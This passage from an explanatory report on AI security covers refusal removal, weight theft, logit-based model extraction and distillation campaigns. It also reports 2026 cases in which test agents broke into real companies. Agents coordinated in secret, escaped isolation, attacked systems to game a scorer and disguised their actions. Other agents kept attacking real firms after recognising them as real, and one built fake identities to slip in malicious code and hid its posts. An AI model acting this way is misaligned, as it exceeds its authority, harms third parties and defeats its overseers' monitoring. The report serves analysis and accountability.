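Here r has length 1, and the subtracted term is the part of W's output that points along r. If r were (1, 0) and a layer's output were (3, 5), the edited layer would produce (0, 5). The model can no longer produce the signal that leads to a refusal, and the rest of its activity changes little. The method worked on 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated the attack during training. Their software repeatedly fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful examples, measured how well the attack worked, and adjusted the original weights to make the same attack less effective next time. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this defence and another, and found that small changes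 to the fine-tuning, such as shuffling the examples differently, could defeat them.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, and their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information placed in the context, so a well-informed attacker would get some help from them. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because removing information about software flaws would make a model program poorly.

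### Stolen and open-weight models

Someone who steals a model's weights can use them in all the ways people can use an open-weight model. In both cases, the developer cannot recall the copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes weaknesses that a stolen model would share.

A stolen model may have abilities that its developer would never have released as open weights. A developer that plans to publish weights can filter the training data, test the model with its safeguards removed, and hold it back if the result is too dangerous. A developer that expects to keep its weights secret may rely on classifiers and account bans, which do not restrict someone who has stolen the weights.

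Publishing a model gives it to everyone, including researchers who look for its flaws and companies that use it for defence. A thief may keep the copy secret, and the developer may never notice the theft because copying leaves the original in place. Theft by one intelligence service gives fewer people access to the model than publication does, but the public and other governments get no warning that they need to prepare.

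RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value if anyone can download it. It argues that, before publishing a model's weights, developers should consider whether its risks justify controlling access. Who is responsible for harm done with an open-weight model is a separate question.

### How weights could leave a developer

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some work against any organization, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting unpatched software. An attacker can also tamper with equipment before the developer buys it, enter a data centre, or bribe or threaten an employee. A few are specific to AI, such as getting a model that has access to its own servers to help with the theft.

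RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It usually included an attack only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world against some kind of digital system. It also included some newer attacks that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few advanced ones that several experts said states had used in secret. The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. The averages of their estimates were rough, and some experts disagreed strongly.

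Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A developer is at SL3, for example, if its defences would probably stop attackers of the third class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of such an operation | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 | Basic measures such as software updates, sound passwords and malware protection |
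| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good commercial practice, such as two-step logins, network monitoring and tests by outside specialists |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, and a programme to detect disloyal staff |
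| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Much stricter isolation, hardware that protects weights while the model runs, and tight limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, heavily guarded buildings, closely checked suppliers, and probably help from government |

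A developer that sells access to a model cannot keep the weights offline, because the servers that handle customer requests use them. The developer's own researchers also work with the weights. RAND therefore recommends interfaces that let people use a model without being able to read or copy the whole file of weights.

The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection carrying ten gigabits a second, but would need about 185 days if the developer limited outgoing data to one megabit a second. That limit would still allow around 30,000 tokens of text a second, assuming four bytes per token. A thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each parameter less precisely, but copying it would still take about 46 days.

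The sizes in the table date from 2024, when a complex intrusion needed many skilled people. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI. The case suggests that developers can no longer judge an attacker's abilities by team size, although access to some of a company's systems is not access to its weights. Defenders can use the same AI tools, so it is unclear how much weaker a given level of protection has become.

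### Preparing for SL5, and protecting ideas

The first version of a detailed SL5 standard appeared in 2026. It concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing secure buildings, buying suitable hardware and training organisations to run them. Developers can't rebuild a data centre quickly when a threat becomes urgent, so the standard argues that this work has to start now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. It also says that private companies may be unable to match some government security capabilities and may need the state's help.

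A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still have its knowledge of how to train them stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five security levels matched to the same classes of attacker.

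Limits on outgoing data offer little protection against the theft of techniques, because a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to give away an important one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy. Each employee knows only the parts of a project that their work requires, so someone who bribes one researcher gets only part of the method.

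The lower security levels mostly extend normal corporate practice. The highest two could require isolated buildings, close investigation of staff, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers usually make progress by discussing one another's work, so these measures would slow a developer down. RAND leaves developers to decide which insights deserve such protection by weighing the value of each against the burden of protecting it.

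### The SL3 rating

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. Defences at that level should stop criminals but not a determined state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it.

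Gupta's newspaper article *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, who has researched how both developers protect their systems and used to work for the National Security Council, as saying they were "not even fully" at SL3. Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, which could slow the companies' work. She wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and that somebody should require them to.

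OpenAI replied that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Protothema. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, and that defending against states needed more investment and cooperation with government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. If so, the assessors could have missed both defences and weaknesses that outsiders can't observe.

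The companies' exact position around SL3 is therefore uncertain. The more important claim, that they couldn't reliably stop a capable state, has better support because Anthropic concedes it. In an August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said no frontier developer was yet able to stop them. OpenAI made no comparable admission in its reported reply.

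The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US officials said the danger was not immediate or widespread. A state that stole a model able to make such discoveries might use the model to read encrypted messages it had already intercepted.

### Known leaks and feared thefts

RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both developers had willingly shared the weights, and someone with access passed them on,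 so neither leak began with hackers breaking into the developer's servers.

Thieves have also taken secrets other than weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems that held its models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The files in that case were mainly about the chips and software of Google's supercomputers.

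There is no confirmed public case of a state or criminal group stealing a frontier model's weights from its developer's servers, the kind of theft that SL4 and SL5 are meant to prevent. A theft could have gone unreported, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet and the victim might not know. Still, claims that states already have these weights are speculation.

### Reading a model's size from its answers

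An attacker without access to the servers can still learn something about a model's weights from its answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published in 2024 by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes an attack that recovered one layer of several commercial models.

The last step in a language model is a multiplication. The earlier layers turn the context into a list of numbers, h. A matrix W then turns h into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

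logits = W·h

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h contains only a few thousand numbers. The length of h is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and it gives a good idea of the model's size. Developers of closed models often keep the width secret.

For example, suppose a tiny model's h has two numbers, a and b, and its vocabulary has three tokens whose logits are a, b and a+b. One prompt might produce the logits (2, 3, 5) and another (4, 1, 5), but the third logit is always the sum of the first two. An outsider who collects enough of these lists will find that each contains only two independent numbers, and can conclude that the model's width is 2.

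The same reasoning works for a full-size model. Suppose an attacker sends 5,000 varied prompts and arranges the resulting lists of logits as the columns of a table. The table equals W multiplied by a matrix containing the 5,000 versions of h. Its rank, the largest number of columns that aren't combinations of one another, can't exceed the length of h. If the rank is 4,096, that is almost certainly the length of h, which is the model's width. Computers round their results, so the attacker uses a standard calculation to separate real patterns from rounding errors.

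OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, not complete lists of logits, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of different tokens in turn until each token appeared among the most likely, then worked out its original score. For under $20, they confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and recovered the matrix W for each, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They estimated that recovering the matrix for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

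OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Even before those changes, an attacker who had W could not run the model without the earlier layers. Companies that want to reproduce a rival's abilities use distillation instead.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that learns in distillation the student and the model it imitates the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the modern method in 2015, mainly as a way to make large models smaller and cheaper to run. At each point in a text, the teacher gives a probability p(t) to every possible next token t, and the student gives its own probability q(t). Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss, added up over many texts:

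loss = −Σ p(t)·log q(t)

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss, calculated with natural logarithms, is about 0.89, and it reaches its minimum of about 0.80 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student therefore learns which token the teacher rates most likely and how likely it rates the alternatives.

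An outside customer usually gets only the teacher model's text, not the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible token. The student model can still train on that text by raising the probability it gives to each token the teacher chose. The text contains less information than the full set of probabilities, so the student needs more examples.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how well training one model on another's outputs can work. It had its model R1 write out reasoning and solutions for difficult problems, then fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a demanding American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47%. Nobody had grounds to object, because R1 was DeepSeek's own model.

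Developers often hide a model's full written reasoning from customers because it is such useful training material. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

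Distillation gives a rival less than stealing the weights would. The rival must start with a reasonably capable student model, pay for the queries and the training, and accept an imitation that may fail on subjects the training examples didn't cover. The student also doesn't necessarily learn to refuse what the teacher refuses, since the rival chooses which answers to train it on.

### The advisory against six Chinese companies

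Public accusations grew during 2026. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account helps explain why monitoring each account separately could miss a campaign. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries. According to an April White House memo it quotes, foreign organisations, mainly in China, were using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models.

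On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the government technology publication MeriTalk, the agencies claimed that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. Two days later Anthropic published a report that again named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories it accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

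The agencies also claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. The reported volume isn't enough to tell whether this is true. One billion tokens is about 0.01% of the 11 trillion that a large model may need for its first stage of training, so the companies must have used mostly other data for that stage. But a billion well-chosen tokens could help a lot later, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write programs and use tools. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples show how much a relatively small collection can add.

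American officials also differ in emphasis on how much the copies are worth. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in the April memo that models built by distillation rest on fragile foundations, according to Axios. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned in September that distillation threatened to close American companies' lead, according to AFCEA, a defence-technology association. Both could be right if distilled models are nearly as good now but fall behind when American developers block further queries.

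CISA recommends that developers share information with cloud platforms and with the resellers through which many customers reach a model. It also suggests subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that a model trained on them learns less. Honest customers who are wrongly suspected would also get worse answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a company can get around such defences by buying records of other people's conversations with a model, without ever opening an account with the developer.

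The White House has promised to share information, help companies coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Commentary in Lawfare welcomed the quick response but described these commitments as disappointing.

### Whether distillation is theft

The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports Kratsios's view that there is nothing innovative about extracting and copying what American companies have invented, and nothing truly open about open models built that way. On this view, someone who distills a model benefits from research that somebody else paid for, just as someone who steals its weights does.

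After distillation, the developer still has its model, the weights remain secret, and the developer may have received payment for the answers. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the advisory accepts distillation as a legitimate and useful technique in AI research. American developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and many writers and publishers have sued them for it. A developer that defends this practice can't easily argue that learning from someone else's text is always theft.

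American trade-secret law allows a company to work out a rival's secret by studying a lawfully obtained product, but it forbids obtaining the secret through misrepresentation or by inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. An ordinary customer who trains a model on another model's answers may break the terms of service, which is usually a matter of contract. Opening thousands of accounts in false names and using jailbreaks to reach reasoning that the developer has hidden look much more like misappropriation. It is still uncertain whether answers that a company sells to the public can count as its secret. "Theft" is therefore a fair description of some of the alleged methods but a poor one of distillation itself.

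Martindale reports that China responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. DeepSeek had addressed a similar accusation a year before the advisory, in material accompanying its September 2025 paper in Nature. It said that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since such text is now common on the web, but it wouldn't explain the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic later described.

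Outsiders can't easily test either side's claims, because the most direct evidence is in the American developers' account records and the Chinese companies' training data. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a commentator named Qian, who says that beliefs about Chinese copying are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

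## Break-ins by the developers' own agents in 2026, and who answered for them

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems over several days, although nobody had told them to. Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute soon had to explain similar cases. No outside attacker was to blame, so the question of responsibility falls on the organisations that built the models, designed the tests and ran the systems that the agents entered.

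The tests behind most of these cases measured how well a model can attack computers, which helps a developer decide what safeguards the model needs before release. In a common type, called capture the flag, an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag, as proof. Testers usually switch off the classifiers that would block such work, to measure everything the model can do. That leaves only the isolation of the test network and whatever restraint the model learned in training to keep the attack away from real systems.

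### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

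OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the behaviour to training runs in May, when agents that couldn't get the files they needed started leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around the same time. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders linked it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

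On 4 July the agents crashed the service by overloading it. Responders then found the intrusion, took the service offline and blocked the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The incident response leaders still didn't realise that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

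On 8 July agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did next from their messages and written reasoning. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

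The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face's customers had left exposed online and flaws they found in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal services. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also used four accounts belonging to customers of other online services.

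Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

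OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it later paused other work.

### What the agents were trying to do

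OpenAI first said the agents attacked Hugging Face to copy the test's solutions from its database. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge them. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and took it to mean that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. OpenAI wasn't actually using such a check, so an agent could have submitted the flag it had calculated and received full marks.

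The design of the test contributed to this. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also let some agents work far longer than its products allow, and those that worked longest were the most likely to join in.

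Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program that it could query but not inspect. The agent found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made the model more likely to try similar things again. In another exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time. The site's interface had no way to set it, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

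Impossible tasks and misplaced rewards help explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but the agents also disregarded OpenAI's instruction to use only the specified flaw. According to METR, they acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, then gave reasons for joining anyway, such as helping their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, an agent disguised some of its actions, although all the examples METR found were small trials.

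An agent can break into a system it has no right to enter even if it acts carefully and doesn't mean to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

METR's investigation was independent only within limits that OpenAI had agreed to. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, a restriction Fortune (2026) also noted, and could remove non-public information from what they published. OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings was outside the agreed scope. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says OpenAI was forthcoming and supplied more data when asked.

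The researchers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad course of events is well supported because Hugging Face and OpenAI each have records of it, but METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain.

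### Anthropic's cases and its change of mind

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for similar incidents, and by the following day it had found break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. All three happened during capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, a company that Anthropic pays to help test its models. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag.

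In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it recognised at some point in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package index. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

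Anthropic initially called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what its developer intends. The models had false information about where they were, and Anthropic was encouraged that the newest one had stopped by itself. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour.

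A longer assessment by Anthropic explains the change. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the original runs, changed the evidence the models saw and recorded what they did next. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 given the same evidence without the run's history were much more likely to judge the systems real. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

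Anthropic now attributes the break-ins partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

These reruns are the clearest evidence that the misconfiguration and the models' disregard of limits were separate problems. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all the break-ins, so the misconfiguration was a necessary cause. But if it had been the only problem, Mythos 5 should have stopped when given stronger signs that the systems were real. When Anthropic simulated a similar test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly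 writing that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

The first search also missed a case, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, in another test built by Irregular. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its agreement with METR gives METR at least eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, which are better terms than METR had at OpenAI.

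Meta has confirmed a similar case. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta said a mistake by its evaluator gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company, which Meta didn't name. The Information reported that the model also made changes inside that company's systems, but Meta has not confirmed this.

### The UK institute's runs with open internet access

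The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). AISI cautions that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

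That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

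Misconfiguration played a part here too, since in some runs the prompt wrongly led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. An explicit ban might have helped. After its own incident, OpenAI repeated a version of its test with the software and standing instructions from its programming product, and found in preliminary experiments that these additions could cut the rate of out-of-bounds break-ins by more than 99%. It is surprising that experienced testers had left such instructions out, though AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed them.

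The incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were, though Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether they were. AISI has no model to sell, and the companies had to admit that they had not noticed their own agents breaking into other people's systems.

### Who noticed, and when the victims heard

| Tester and model | When it happened | Who noticed | When the tester told those affected | When the tester went public |
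|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which stopped it by 13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still to be reached on 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: early version of Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | Before it went public | September |
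| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | AISI, on 28 July | GitHub before 4 August | 4 August |

Most of the delay came before the tester knew what had happened. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic notified the first three organisations three days after finding the break-ins. But the earliest of those break-ins was about three months old by then, and the January break-in went undiscovered for more than six months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. They would probably never have known if OpenAI's announcement hadn't prompted Anthropic to look.

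Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so there was time to intervene. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AISI's security team did catch its agents through general monitoring of data leaving its network, but this took up to three days from the first unsanctioned action. The team then stopped the runs within an hour.

Better monitoring may not be enough, because some monitors are language models that read an agent's written reasoning and can be misled by it. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that watched the model's actions and could block them did better.

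These cases are unlikely to be the only ones. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Many of these are less serious than a break-in at another company, but METR wants developers to track them all and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst.

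### Developer, contractor or victim

The American government's most direct statement about blame followed a case involving one of its own websites. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk. On 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, used the case to argue for stricter reporting. He said the government had told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and stop it happening again. He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack government or private websites.

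A developer might blame its contractor for leaving the connection open. Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, it said that finding such problems only showed the need for rigorous testing. The tests did reveal how the models behave, but they harmed companies that had never agreed to take part.

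Still, Anthropic shares the blame with the contractor. It wrote the prompt, supplied the models without their usual safeguards and could have checked the connections or read the logs. It acknowledges most of this, and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI has less reason to blame anyone else, because it ran the test environment its agents escaped from, and its own staff had investigated two earlier alerts.

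Better security at the victims would have stopped some of the break-ins. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login, and the security company's scanner apparently treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. But the agents got into Hugging Face partly through previously unknown flaws, and a weak password doesn't give a stranger permission to use it. Poor security also doesn't explain why the agents were attacking real companies.

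Clayton's rule suits the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the developer chose the test and could have stopped it, but it fits the British case less well. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's product, but AISI gave it the challenge, the internet connection and permission to run without classifiers. If the developer answers for whatever its product does, Anthropic is responsible for a test it didn't run. AISI didn't take that view. It notified GitHub and others the agents had affected, and published a list of changes to how it runs its tests.

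## How responsibility is divided between developers, deployers and users

Clayton's rule that developers are responsible for what their products do is easiest to apply when the developer also runs the product, but usually another organisation runs it. The company with the email assistant decided which files the assistant could open and whether it could send mail, without consulting the model's developer. If the assistant then sends a customer's file to a thief, both organisations could have done something to prevent it, and each has a reason to blame the other.

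### Who controls the measures that work

| Harm | Most useful measures | Who controls them | What others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from poisoned data | Choosing training data, examining the weights | Developer | The deployer can restrict an agent's actions |
| Malicious package or connector | Pinning versions, checking the publisher | Whoever installs it | The package index can remove it, usually after some harm |
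| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Refusal training, classifiers, account bans | Developer | The deployer can identify its own users and report abuse |
| Prompt injection | Fewer permissions, approval of risky steps | Deployer | The developer can make attacks succeed less often |
| Theft of weights | Isolated systems, few copies, limits on outgoing data | Developer and its hosting platform | Very little |
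| Break-in by an agent under test | Closed network, live monitoring, clear limits | Whoever runs the test | The model's developer can warn the tester how the model behaves |

Users have very little control over the security of an AI system. An employee who tells an assistant to "deal with this morning's mail" can't see instructions hidden in an email as white text, and has no say in the assistant's permissions. Users can follow the company's rules, report odd behaviour and avoid misusing the system. The attacker deserves most of the blame, but victims can rarely find attackers or make them pay compensation, so most disputes are about who else should have prevented the attack.

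### Four guides, one leak

Governments and industry groups have published non-binding guides to dividing responsibility. The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA are for providers of AI systems or components. The UK government's code has 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of old models, and names the parties each one mainly concerns. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, divides an AI system into five layers and aims to make exactly one party accountable for each component. In *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, the software trade association BSA argues that lawmakers should match each company's duties to its role and the information it has.

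The UK government meant its code to become an international standard. Three months after the code came out, the European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a technical specification. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223. National standards organisations had voted to approve it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026). Companies don't have to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires it, but customers can write it into their contracts, and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

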